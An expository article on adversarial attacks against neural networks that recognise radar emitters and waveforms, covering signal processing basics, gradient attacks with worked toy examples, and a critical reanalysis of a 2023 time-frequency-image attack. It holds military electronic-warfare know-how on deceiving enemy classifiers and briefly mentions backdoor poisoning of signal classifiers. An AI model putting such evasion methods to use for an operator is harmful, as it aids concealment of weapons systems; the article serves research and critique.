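# Adversarial attacks on neural recognition of radar emitters and waveforms in electronic intelligence

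## How a radar is recognised from its signals, and how a neural classifier is misled

Electronic intelligence, or ELINT, is intelligence drawn from signals that carry no messages, chiefly those of radars. A radar has to transmit to work, and a receiver within range can pick up its pulses without transmitting. An analyst or a computer can often tell from those pulses what type of radar it is, whether it is searching or tracking, and sometimes which individual set it is. Military users care about the type mostly because it helps identify the ship, aircraft or missile battery that carries the radar. The observed radar is called the emitter, and the side that listens is called the interceptor.

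Much recent research on recognising emitters relies on neural networks, which have a weakness already familiar from computer vision. A small, carefully chosen change to the input can change the output. The emitter's side designs the signal and so controls much of the input. Engineers have only recently begun to study whether that side can exploit this control, and how much doing so would degrade the radar's performance. Almost all of this work has been done in simulation.

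*AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces automatic recognition to the 1980s, and *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1990 paper by Gregory Willson on classifying radars with a neural network. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) mentions three later programmes of DARPA, the American defence research agency, on machine learning for radio signals, adaptive electronic warfare and radar countermeasures. An early study of attacks on such recognisers, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018), found that a network for classifying radio signals was extremely susceptible to them. Most attack methods still come from work on communication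 signals, which differ in format from radar signals, but the mathematics of the attack is the same.

### From one pulse to a named radar

A radar pulse reaches the interceptor's antenna along with noise, communication signals and the pulses of other radars. The receiver first has to detect the pulse, which the simplest design does by checking whether the energy in a frequency band has risen above a threshold. According to *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (2025), the receiver then usually separates radar signals from communication signals, divides the radar signals into pulsed and continuous ones, and describes each pulse with a pulse descriptor word (PDW).

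A pulse descriptor word (PDW) is a short record of one pulse. Its time of arrival is when the pulse reached the receiver, and its carrier frequency is the frequency of the radio wave inside the pulse. Pulse width is how long the pulse lasted, amplitude is how strong it was on arrival, and direction of arrival is the bearing it came from, which the receiver usually measures with an array of antennas. The emitter's side sets the frequency, width and timing. It has less control over amplitude, which also depends on distance and on where the radar's antenna is pointing, and it can change the direction only by moving the radar. All five measurements contain errors. In the simulated data of *Deinterleaving RADAR emitters with optimal transport distances* (2023), for example, the receiver sometimes split a weak pulse into pieces and so badly misjudged its width.

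An invented stretch of eight pulses might look like this, with amplitude in decibels relative to one milliwatt (dBm):

| Pulse | Time of arrival (µs) | Carrier frequency (MHz) | Width (µs) | Amplitude (dBm) | Direction (°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9,400 | 1.0 | −52 | 41 |
| 2 | 250 | 9,406 | 0.8 | −60 | 44 |
| 3 | 950 | 9,405 | 0.8 | −61 | 43 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 9,401 | 1.0 | −52 | 42 |
| 5 | 1,650 | 9,406 | 0.9 | −60 | 44 |
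| 6 | 2,000 | 9,400 | 1.0 | −53 | 41 |
| 7 | 2,350 | 9,405 | 0.8 | −61 | 44 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 9,401 | 1.1 | −54 | 42 |

Suppose a receiver records eight pulses from two radars, with successive gaps of 250, 700, 50, 650, 350, 350 and 650 µs. Pulses 1, 4, 6 and 8 come from one radar and are 1,000 µs apart, while the other four come from the second radar and are 700 µs apart. Mixing the two trains hides this regularity. The time between the starts of successive pulses from one radar is its pulse repetition interval (PRI), and separating the mixed stream into one train per radar is called deinterleaving. Older methods look for the PRI by counting time differences between pulses, while others group pulses by direction, frequency and width.

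*Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (2026) calls deinterleaving the first and most critical stage of processing, since every later stage works on the pulse trains it produces and inherits any errors in them. If the receiver missed pulse 6, the first radar's intervals would appear to be 1,000 and 2,000 µs, and a later classifier might take that for a different timing pattern.

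Wu and colleagues list six basic types of pulse repetition interval (PRI): constant; jittered, which varies at random about a mean; staggered, which cycles through a few fixed values; sliding, which rises or falls steadily; wobulated, which rises and falls in a smooth wave; and dwell-and-switch, which holds one value for a time and then moves to another. Different patterns go with different radar functions, so the pattern is evidence of what the radar is doing.

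The interceptor can also measure how frequency or phase changes within a pulse, which is called intrapulse modulation. It can use the frequency, pulse interval and modulation to classify the radar's type and mode. It may then try to distinguish individual radars of the same model by small hardware differences, a task known as specific emitter identification. Finally, it compares the result with a threat library, a stored table of known radars and their parameter ranges. The order can vary. *BladeSEI* (2026), which introduces a dataset for identifying individual radars, suggests that hardware features could help at the earlier deinterleaving stage, where ordinary parameters overlap.

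### Waveforms, and what a radar may want to hide

Radars modulate their pulses mainly to distinguish targets at similar ranges, rather than to hinder interception. A plain 10 µs pulse can separate two targets only if they are at least about 1,500 m apart in range. If the radar sweeps the frequency through 10 MHz during the same 10 µs, its receiver can compress the echo and separate targets 15 m apart. A matched filter compresses the echo by correlating it with the transmitted waveform, which also maximises the signal-to-noise ratio.

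Recognition experiments commonly use four families of modulation. A chirp, or linear frequency modulation, sweeps the carrier frequency steadily up or down. A Barker code switches the phase between two opposite values, following one of the few known short sequences that correlate very weakly with shifted copies of themselves. A Costas code hops to each frequency in a set once, in an order that makes a shifted copy coincide with the original in at most one hop. Polyphase codes, such as the Frank and P1 to P4 codes, step the phase through many values to approximate a chirp.

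A long coded pulse also needs less peak power. In the example above, the radar could put the same energy on the target with a hundredth of the peak power of a plain 0.1 µs pulse. The interceptor does not know the code, so it cannot apply the matched filter and has to find a faint pulse in the noise. A waveform that spreads its energy over time and frequency to avoid interception is called a low-probability-of-intercept (LPI) waveform.

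LPI design is meant to prevent detection. A radar's operators might instead accept detection but want the interceptor to be unable to identify the radar, or to mistake it for another. An attack on a recogniser concerns a signal that the interceptor has already received, perhaps quite well, and does not in itself conceal the transmission. Avoiding detection and avoiding recognition are easily confused because a faint signal is also hard to classify. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* (2025), a review of pulse-sorting methods, notes that weak signals lead to lost pulses and larger measurement errors.

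The difference between trying to go unrecognised and trying to pass for another radar depends on the recogniser. A closed-set classifier can only output one of the classes in its training data. The same review warns that such models may force an unknown signal into the most similar known class, so a failure to recognise the signal produces a wrong identification. Only a recogniser with "unknown" among its possible outputs can report a signal as unrecognised.

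### Where neural networks sit, and what they take in

Neural networks are now used at most stages after detection. For deinterleaving, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WVEmbs with its Masking*, feed normalised PDWs to a network that sorts them pulse by pulse. *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* instead uses a network to separate the mixed raw signal before any PDWs are produced. In classification, the choice of input matters most to an attacker because it determines which changes to the signal can reach the network.

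Raw samples keep the most detail. The receiver records the signal at each instant as two numbers, the in-phase and quadrature components (I and Q), which together give the wave's amplitude and phase. Abissamra, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Applied in Automatic Modulation Classification of Radar Signals*, trained networks on simulated signals of 1,024 such pairs in eleven classes, including chirps, Barker, Costas, Frank and P1 to P4 codes, and plain noise. Their recurrent network, which processes the samples in order, reached 90% accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio of −2.66 dB, where the signal has a little over half the power of the noise. Their convolutional network, which responds to short local patterns, needed 1.50 dB to reach the same accuracy. The recurrent network took 21.33 ms per signal and the convolutional one 1.04 ms. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026),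 in *AI for Wireless Waveform Recognition*, put the time limit for recognising a threat in electronic warfare at typically below 1 ms. On the hardware used, the recurrent network was far too slow for that limit and the convolutional one slightly too slow.

A time-frequency image shows how a pulse's energy is spread over time and frequency. A chirp appears as a sloping line and a Costas code as scattered dashes, and the kind of network built for photographs can classify the image. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, one network averaged 94.93% accuracy over 15 signal types at −12 dB, where the noise is about sixteen times as strong as the signal, but it misclassified about 5% of the Frank and P1 to P4 signals. Another network in the survey, tested on twelve signal types under similarly heavy noise, mistook about 27% of P1 codes for P4. Comparisons between such figures mean little because,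 as Zhao and colleagues point out, laboratories studying radar intrapulse modulation still rely on their own datasets.

If noise alone can make a classifier mistake P1 for P4, the boundary between the two classes presumably runs close to many signals, so a smaller deliberate change should be enough to confuse them than to confuse a chirp with a Barker code. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) similarly argue that the difficulty of getting one communication signal format accepted as another depends heavily on which two formats they are.

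PDW sequences keep the pattern from pulse to pulse but leave out the waveform inside each pulse. The network in *A Masked Representation Alignment-Based Self-Supervised Learning Method for Radar Emitter Recognition* (2026) takes 64 successive pulses, each described by its PRI, frequency and width. The method averaged 95.04% on data from the same domain as its training data, in experiments that used both simulated and measured pulses.

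Wu and colleagues classified ten simulated emitters by PRI alone, training with 20% of pulses missing and spurious pulses amounting to 40% of the pulse count. A standard convolutional network scored 92.5% under those same conditions. With half the pulses missing and 80% spurious, it scored 48.2%, while Wu and colleagues' method, which varies the noise during training, scored 72.6%. The standard network also dropped to 85.6% on pulse trains cleaner than those in its training data. It had fitted the level of disorder it was trained on, so its accuracy fell when that level changed in either direction, even without an attack.

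The gap between laboratory and field performance looks even wider for identifying individual transmitters. *Deep Learning for Specific Emitter Identification in Modern Electronic Warfare* (Karahan and Battal, 2026) reviews networks that exceed 96% accuracy in controlled laboratory conditions but fall to around 50% in the field, where training samples are few, unknown emitters appear and an opponent may interfere. Part of the problem may be what the networks learn. *BladeSEI* cautions that a model may learn traces of the receiver or the recording session instead of the emitter.

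Measured radar data are scarce because the people who hold them mostly keep them secret. Most of the accuracies above come from computer-generated signals, but some work uses real transmissions. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Oncu and colleagues that sent radar signals over the air to a software-defined radio and classified them in real time with 89.7% accuracy.

### The adversarial example

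An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Let x be the input, y its true label, f the classifier and δ the change, or perturbation. The attacker's problem is then:

find δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In this untargeted form, any wrong label will do. In the targeted form, the attacker wants f(x + δ) = t for a chosen label t, which is usually harder. The bars stand for a measure of size, and ε is the largest size allowed. One common measure is the largest change to any single input value. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) notes that wireless research mostly uses the *l₂* norm, the square root of the summed squares, and the square of that norm is the energy of the perturbation.

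In image recognition, the bound is meant to limit a perturbation to changes a person wouldn't notice. People don't view radar or communication signals in this way, so Flowers and colleagues judge a perturbed communication signal by its bit error rate at the intended receiver. The corresponding test for a radar is whether it can still find its targets.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step:

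x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here L is the loss, which training reduces by adjusting the network's weights θ. The attack keeps θ fixed and changes the input to increase L.

Suppose a toy classifier takes two inputs, the PRI (x₁) and the pulse width (x₂), each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.7. A positive score means "search" and a negative one "track". A radar in search mode with inputs (0.60, 0.40) scores 0.3, so the classifier correctly labels it "search". To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score, which means lowering x₁ and raising x₂. Changing each by ε = 0.1 gives inputs of (0.50, 0.50) and a score of −0.2, so the label becomes "track". The other three ways of changing both inputs by 0.1 leave the label unchanged (raising both, for example, gives a score of 0.4), so a random disturbance of the same size would usually fail.

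The score moved by 0.5, which is ε multiplied by the sum of the weights' sizes, 3 + 2. This sum grows with more inputs. If each of the 2,048 numbers in a signal of 1,024 I/Q pairs had a weight of size 0.1, changing each number by about 0.0024 would move the score by the same amount. This is a large part of why very small perturbations can work on raw signals.

Real networks are not linear, and a gradient measured at the starting point may mislead the attacker further out. The iterated attack, projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps of size α and measures the gradient afresh at each:

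xₜ₊₁ = Π{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))}.

The symbol Π means that after each step the method pulls back any value that has strayed further than ε from where it began. Suppose the toy classifier has a bend in it, with s = 3x₁ + 100(x₂ − 0.44)² − 1.62. The single step of 0.1 overshoots the low point in x₂ and fails, while four steps of 0.025 stay near it and succeed:

| Attack | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Label |
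|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.34 | search |
| Single step of 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.24 | search |
| Iterated, step 1 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.13 | search |
| Iterated, step 2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.04 | search |
| Iterated, step 3 | 0.525 | 0.425 | −0.02 | track |
| Iterated, step 4 | 0.500 | 0.450 | −0.11 | track |

A power ratio is a sensible way to bound the perturbation of a radio signal, and Flowers and colleagues rescale the gradient-sign step to meet a chosen ratio of signal to perturbation. Every complex sample of the sign pattern has the same magnitude, √2, so this ratio determines ε. At 10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power.

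Both toy attacks were white-box attacks, meaning that they used knowledge of the classifier's internals, in this case its weights. A black-box attack is made without that knowledge, but black-box attackers can differ greatly in what else they know. Flowers and colleagues use the term even for an attacker who has the entire training dataset and lacks only the architecture and weights. They also describe a more limited attacker who can only submit a few inputs and observe the labels.

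An attacker without the target's weights can train a surrogate model to stand in for the target and compute the perturbation on that. Success then depends on transfer, which means that a perturbation computed on one network also works against another. In the linear toy example, a surrogate with weights of 2 and −3 has the same signs as the target's weights but different values, so it yields exactly the same perturbation and the attack transfers. With a positive second weight, the surrogate would lead the attacker to lower both inputs, and the attack would fail because the target's score would stay at 0.2.

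Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the target misclassifies. This rate depends heavily on which inputs are counted. For example, the convolutional network of Abissamra and colleagues averaged 83.80% accuracy over its whole test set with no attacker present. An attack that changed nothing would therefore have a success rate of 16.2% over all signals, but zero over only the signals that the network had classified correctly beforehand.

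### Who changes the input

In most of the radar cases, the attacker is the emitter itself. The transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal, and the two travel together to the eavesdropper, which Flowers and colleagues call "self protect". An early example from communications is *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019), in which the transmitter changes its signal so that an intruder misjudges the modulation. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) describes the military version, in which an interceptor with a rejection option may refuse to classify the altered signal. The interceptor then doesn't learn the modulation type, but it does learn that the opponent is transmitting adversarial signals. This would be a poor result for a radar meant to pass as something harmless.

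A second transmitter can also supply the perturbation, which then combines with the radar's signal only at the interceptor's antenna. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, studied this case with eleven communication modulations and simulated fading channels. They write the received signal as

r = H₁x + H₂δ + n,

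where H₁ and H₂ describe the paths from the two transmitters and n is noise. A perturbation designed without regard to H₂ failed, because the path weakened it or turned its phase so that it no longer pushed the input towards the boundary. A perturbation designed for the path to one receiver worked there and failed at another, unless the attacker took all the paths into account together. Kim and colleagues also assume that the perturbation arrives in step with the signal. For a radar pulse lasting a microsecond, on a frequency that may change with the next pulse, that is a demanding assumption, though less so if the second transmitter belongs to the radar's own side and knows its schedule.

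An attacker who can tamper with the training data, which is known as poisoning, does not need to change the signal with such precision later. In one form of poisoning, called a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples, and the trained network behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. Kim and colleagues mention an attack on a modulation classifier that used small phase shifts as the trigger, and *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026) addresses the same kind of threat. Interceptors build their collections partly from radar transmissions, so the radar's operators might have some influence over the data without access to the interceptor's computers.

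### What the emitter knows

An emitter that alters its own signal has a real advantage over the second transmitter. It knows x exactly, it can place δ to the nanosecond, and both pass along the same path, so that the interceptor receives

r = H(x + δ) + n.

If the propagation path only weakens the signal and shifts its phase, it does the same to the perturbation, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Reflections from terrain or buildings complicate this by mixing delayed copies of the whole signal.

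The emitter's operator does not know H, because they do not know where the interceptor is and cannot measure the path. They do not know the receiver either. Flowers and colleagues note that a receiver's filters can remove parts of the perturbation outside the band, its amplifiers can distort the signal, and its analogue-to-digital converter can round values into steps. Timing also matters. Suppose the perturbation alternates in sign from one sample to the next, to match the alternating weights of a linear classifier. If the receiver starts its window one sample late, every sign is paired with the wrong weight and the perturbation pushes the score the other way. At the 100 MHz sampling rate of the data that Abissamra and colleagues used, one sample is 10 ns. A convolutional network is less sensitive to such shifts, but Flowers and colleagues conclude that noise and offsets in time and frequency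 can still impair an attack considerably, even when the attacker has the network's weights.

The emitter usually lacks those as well, and it rarely finds out whether an attack has worked, because a passive interceptor sends nothing back. Published studies often give the attacker much of this missing knowledge. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), stronger perturbations reduced an eavesdropper's accuracy to a low level, but the transmitter knew both the eavesdropper's classifier and the time-frequency transform that prepared the classifier's input.

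An attacker can compute which pixels of a time-frequency image to change, but a radar can only transmit a waveform, and an arbitrarily altered image may not correspond to one. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) approaches the problem from the radar transmitter's side and proposes a method for converting the altered image back into a time-domain signal.

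## Changing a pulse's time-frequency image: the 2023 experiment with Barker, Costas and chirp signals

*Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, by Ruinan Ma and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology, dates from October 2023. They knew of attacks on networks that take radar samples directly as input, but of none on networks that take time-frequency images. They proposed one attack that changes the image and another that changes the signal behind it, and tested both on simulated signals without transmitting any.

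Two years earlier, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Deception on Deep-Learning Based Radio Waveforms Classification*, had used a saliency map to alter simulated radar and communication waveforms. The map ranks input values by how strongly each one affects the network's output, so the attacker can concentrate on the most influential ones. The altered signals lowered the classifier's accuracy at both high and low signal-to-noise ratios. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Electromagnetic signal no-targeted smooth adversarial attack method based on Jacobian saliency map*, also used a saliency map and smoothed the perturbation to make it harder to notice. They report success rates above 90% on networks trained with public data.

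### From a pulse to an image

Ma and colleagues made their images with the short-time Fourier transform, which takes the signal in short stretches and measures how strongly each frequency is present in each stretch:

X(t, f) = ∫ x(τ) h(τ − t) e^(−j2πfτ) dτ.

Here x is the signal and h is a window, a function that is zero except over a short interval. Changing t slides the window along the signal. The exponential is a wave of frequency f, so the integral is large when the part of the signal inside the window contains that frequency.

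The length of the window affects how sharply a chirp appears in the image. A 1 µs window can separate frequencies about 1 MHz apart. A chirp that sweeps 10 MHz in 10 µs moves only 1 MHz in that time, so it appears as a fairly thin sloping line. A 5 µs window could separate frequencies 0.2 MHz apart, but the chirp would move 5 MHz within the window, and the line would smear.

Each X(t, f) is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of that frequency at that time, and its phase gives the wave's position within its cycle. The image keeps only the magnitude. Ma and colleagues converted the magnitudes into colours using the standard parula scale, so the network received a colour picture with red, green and blue channels.

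### The attack on the image

An iterated attack such as projected gradient descent can overfit the surrogate network so much that it fails against any other. To counter this, Ma and colleagues' image attack, DITIMI-FGSM, combines three techniques from research on photographs: random changes to the input, smoothing of the gradient, and momentum.

At each step the algorithm may first distort the image at random, with probability p, and it then computes the gradient of the loss on the result. It smooths the gradient by averaging each pixel's value with those of its neighbours, using a set of weights W. Finally it scales the smoothed gradient and adds it to a running total of earlier ones:

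gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + (W ∗ ∇L) / ‖W ∗ ∇L‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)}.

The factor μ controls how much of the old total carries over. Clipping keeps every pixel within 10 levels of its original value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Since α is one level, a pixel needs at least ten steps to reach the limit.

Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel is +0.3, −0.1, +0.3 and −0.1 over four steps. An attack without momentum would move the pixel up, down, up and down, ending where it began. With μ = 1 the running total is 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, always positive, so the pixel rises by four levels. Smoothing has a similar effect across neighbouring pixels. If three neighbours have gradients of 2, −1 and 2, a plain average gives the middle one a value of 1, so it moves up with the others. The perturbation then consists more of patches than of isolated dots, and depends less on exactly which pixels the surrogate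 relies on.

Ma and colleagues did not test the three remedies separately, so we can't tell from their results which ones helped. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) later did, though on raw samples and with the roles reversed. The attacker is a jammer that sends false echoes to a radar and tries to make the radar's network misidentify the type of jamming. Across nine simulated networks, attacks with momentum alone fooled networks other than the surrogate 43.61% of the time, and attacks that also distorted the input at random did so 44.37% of the time. The attack with smoothing succeeded 30.33% of the time, less often than a single gradient-sign step, which succeeded 40.49% of the time. Xing and colleagues attribute the lower rate to smoothing breaking the close relation between successive samples of a radar signal.

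That explanation may not apply to images, because a chirp still looks like a chirp if it arrives slightly later or on a slightly higher carrier. But attack methods developed for photographs may not suit radar images perfectly either. *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2026), a paper on recognising people from the radar echoes of their walk, describes such methods as having limited effect when the attacker wants an unknown network to give a particular wrong label.

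### From the altered image back to a signal

Ma and colleagues say the altered image cannot be turned back into a signal, because it contains only magnitudes and the inverse transform needs real and imaginary parts. A magnitude of 5 could come from 3 + 4j, −5, or any other complex number 5 units from zero.

This is right for a single number, but "impossible" is too strong for a whole transform, because overlapping windows share samples and so restrict one another's phases. *STFT Phase Retrieval* (2015) proves that the magnitudes determine almost every signal, except for its overall phase, if neighbouring windows overlap, the window is at most half as long as the signal, and the window has no zeros within its length. The proof assumes exact magnitudes, but a colour picture holds rounded ones.

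It also assumes that the magnitudes came from a signal, but after an attack they may not match any signal. The usual remedy is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which *GLA-Grad++* (2025) describes for speech synthesis. The algorithm starts with random phases and inverts the transform to get a signal. It then transforms that signal again, keeps the new phases, restores the wanted magnitudes, and repeats. The final signal has magnitudes close to the wanted ones, but not necessarily the closest possible.

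The transmitting side knows its own signal and therefore the phases, so it can use an easier method. Ma and colleagues' second algorithm, STDS, keeps the real and imaginary parts of the transform throughout. It computes the image from them, passes the image to the surrogate network, and backpropagates the loss gradient through the colour scale to the real and imaginary parts. It changes those parts by a small multiple of the gradient, repeats the process, and finally applies the inverse transform to obtain a waveform.

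A short calculation shows what this does to the phase. Write one value of the transform as z = a + jb. The picture depends on z only through its magnitude |z|, so

∂L/∂a = (∂L/∂|z|) · a/|z| and ∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂|z|) · b/|z|.

For z = 3 + 4j and ∂L/∂|z| = 1, the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), which points directly away from zero. A step of length 0.5 gives 3.3 + 4.4j, which has magnitude 5.5 and the same phase. As long as no step carries a value past zero, the algorithm changes the magnitudes but not the phases.

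Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) do the same thing openly in *Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack*. They save the phases, attack the magnitudes, and recombine the two before inverting. Their target network finds signals in a wide band of spectrum rather than recognising radars, but their measurements of the inversion apply here too. Even without an attack, transforming a signal and inverting it left an average error of 4.692% relative to the size of the signal. They attribute this to the window, the overlap, rounding and the edges of the recording. Their windows of 2,048 samples overlapped by only 48, which probably made it worse. When they limited the attack to 2% of the transform, the resulting signal differed from the original by 9.661% on average and by 17.48% at most. A limit on the image is therefore a poor guide to how much the transmitted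 waveform has changed.

### Edits that belong to no signal

Even when the phases are known, an edited short-time Fourier transform may not correspond to any signal. Because its windows overlap, the transform normally has more values than the signal has samples, and those values cannot all vary independently.

Suppose a transform writes every sample twice, so a sample of 4 becomes (4, 4). If an attacker changes this to (6, 4), the inverse transform has to combine the two values into one sample, and averaging them gives 5. The interceptor then computes its own transform and gets (5, 5) instead of (6, 4). A change to (5, 3) would disappear because the average is still 4.

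Yatabe (2020), in *Consistent ICA*, a study of separating speakers in audio recordings, sets out the general rule. Part of any edit corresponds to a change in the signal, and the rest, ν, corresponds to none. Inversion deletes the rest:

iSTFT(STFT(x) + ν) = x.

One of Yatabe's illustrations shows a time-frequency image of speech with half its values missing at random. Converting the image to a signal and transforming that signal again partly fills the gaps. In another illustration, the same process spreads isolated points along the frequency axis. Sharp differences between neighbouring pixels tend not to survive it, and Ma and colleagues describe their perturbations as looking like noise points on the image.

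This could explain why STDS fooled its own surrogate in only 80% of cases with one network and 90% with another, while the image attack reached 100% with both. It is equally possible that the algorithm stopped too early. Ma and colleagues do not state whether they counted errors on the edited transform or on a new image computed after inverting that transform back into a signal, and only the second count would be useful to a radar operator.

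An attacker can avoid the difficulty by perturbing the samples directly, so that the perturbation is a signal from the start. The short-time Fourier transform consists of multiplications and additions, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to x. *Radar transmitting signal generation method for modulation recognition network stealth* (Zhang, Zhu and Li, 2024), a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2023 work, instead improves the inverse transform. Zhang and colleagues also check in simulation that the radar can still compress its own echoes.

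The published steps of STDS also include no limit on the size of the change, whereas the image attack clips every pixel. Ma and colleagues report an average change of 2.286 in the *l₂* norm, but they measure it on the images and do not relate it to the signal's power. They list tighter limits on the waveform as future work.

### The test and its results

Ma and colleagues simulated Barker, Costas and chirp signals at signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 10 dB. They computed the attacks on five surrogate networks (GoogLeNet, ResNet18, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 and VGG11) with between 5.6 and 114 million weights. They tested the attacks on four smaller networks (ShuffleNet, MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet), of a kind developers often choose for equipment with little computing power. For comparison, they ran the single-step gradient-sign attack, projected gradient descent, and the Carlini–Wagner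 attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate.

The iterative attacks almost always worked against the surrogates themselves. The image attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded in every case, and projected gradient descent succeeded in at least 94.83% of cases. The single-step attack succeeded in between 5% and 63%. These results are respectable for the attacker because a chirp, a Barker code and a Costas code look very different in a time-frequency image, far more so than the polyphase codes that networks confuse even without an attack.

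Transfer to the victims was much less even. Averaging the published success rates over the five surrogates gives these percentages:

| Attack | ShuffleNet | MobileNet | EfficientNet | DenseNet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step gradient sign | 13.2 | 63.4 | 65.4 | 25.3 | 41.8 |
| Projected gradient descent | 16.9 | 51.1 | 65.0 | 7.3 | 35.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.2 | 24.8 | 55.3 | 1.5 | 21.4 |
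| DITIMI-FGSM (image) | 64.9 | 53.0 | 68.9 | 66.4 | 63.3 |
| STDS (signal) | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 58.8 |

The new image attack brought a large gain on ShuffleNet and DenseNet, but it did only slightly better than a single gradient-sign step on EfficientNet and worse on MobileNet. All four target models are convolutional networks, so the experiment did not test transfer to a transformer, which relates distant parts of the input directly. In tests by Xing and colleagues, an older momentum attack transferred from convolutional networks to transformers only 20.30% of the time.

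### Why so many rates stop at two-thirds

The 100 individual transfer rates behind the table are oddly distributed. Thirty-one lie between 66% and 67.5%, and only two are higher. Eleven are exactly 66.67%, though they come from several different attacks, surrogates and victims.

The most likely reason is the number of classes. Nearly all the rates for the image attacks are multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test set of 600 images, presumably 200 of each type. If an attack makes the network label every image "Costas", it gets the 400 Barker and chirp images wrong, and the attack success rate is 400/600, or 66.67%. The rates for STDS are whole percentages, which suggests 100 signals. If the network labelled them all as one class that had 33 signals, it would get 67 wrong, and nine of the 20 transfer rates for STDS are exactly 67%.

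This is an inference from the numbers, because Ma and colleagues do not publish a confusion matrix, the table of which class the network mistook for which. The same total would arise if the network confused two of the types with each other and always recognised the third. In both cases the network recognises one of the three types every time, so the attack does not protect a radar that uses it. The attack was therefore probably less selective than the average transfer of over 60% reported for both methods suggests. That figure is close to what an interceptor's network would produce if its output no longer depended on its input.

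Some results did exceed the ceiling. The image attack computed on ResNet18 fooled EfficientNet in 84% of cases, which requires errors in all three classes. Rates were even higher between closely related networks, at 96.83% from VGG11 to VGG13 and 91.17% in the other direction. In these cases the perturbation must really have transferred, and Ma and colleagues reasonably point out that many developers start from the same few published designs. But attacks did not always transfer well between related networks, and the one computed on VGG19 fooled VGG11 only 16.17% of the time.

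The single-step attack gives more reason to suspect that the victim networks are fragile. Perturbations computed on ConvNeXt fooled ConvNeXt itself in 5% of cases, but MobileNet in 56.67% and EfficientNet in 66.17%. A perturbation built from one network's gradient should normally harm that network most. Since these perturbations fooled the other two networks more than ten times as often, those networks may simply be reacting to the disturbance, whatever its direction.

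### Clean accuracy and random noise

Ma and colleagues do not report two ordinary measurements that would help to settle this. One is the victim models' accuracy on unaltered images, which matters because the success rates include any errors the models would have made without the attack.

Under the Carlini–Wagner attack with the least effective surrogate, ShuffleNet and DenseNet misclassified none of the altered images and MobileNet only 0.33%. The attack is unlikely to have corrected existing errors, so these three networks were presumably almost perfect before it. EfficientNet misclassified at least 39.83% of images under every image attack. It may have been very easy to disturb, or it may have been a poor classifier before the attacks, and the published figures fit both explanations.

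The other missing measurement is a control with random noise of equal power. For the image attack, the control would change each pixel by the same amount as the attack does, but up or down at random. For STDS, it would replace the perturbation of the waveform with random noise of the same energy. Comparing the results would show how much of EfficientNet's 66% error rate came from using the gradient and how much random noise of that power would have caused anyway.

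Li and colleagues ran this control on their signal-detection network, using mean average precision, which rises towards 1 as the network finds and labels more signals correctly. The network scored 0.815 on clean signals. Random noise at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the size of the transform left the score between 0.816 and 0.831, while the iterated attack at only 2% cut it to 0.534. Li and colleagues note that earlier work on communication signals, including that of Flowers and colleagues, had made the same comparison with similar results. The control was therefore established in the field by 2023, and there is good reason to expect that a well-made attack on radar images would pass it, though the networks attacked in the 2023 experiment might still have failed it.

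Later tests are easier to interpret. Xing and colleagues used ten classes of simulated jamming and report clean accuracy above 98% for all nine networks, so errors the networks made without an attack can account for at most about two percentage points of any success rate. Their own attack had an average success rate of 67.01% against networks other than the surrogate. This is close to two-thirds only by coincidence, since a network that assigned every signal to the same one of ten equal classes would be wrong 90% of the time.

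Xing and colleagues also addressed a weakness that the 2023 attack shares with many others. Ma and colleagues computed the perturbation for the signal as received, including noise, and assumed that the transmitting side knows the characteristics of the noise. It might know the usual noise strength, but it can't know in advance the particular noise that will enter the interceptor's receiver with a pulse. At −10 dB, that noise has ten times the power of the signal. Xing and colleagues instead averaged the gradient at each step over ten copies of the signal with random time shifts, phase rotations and added noise, so that the perturbation would not depend on one exact version of the input.

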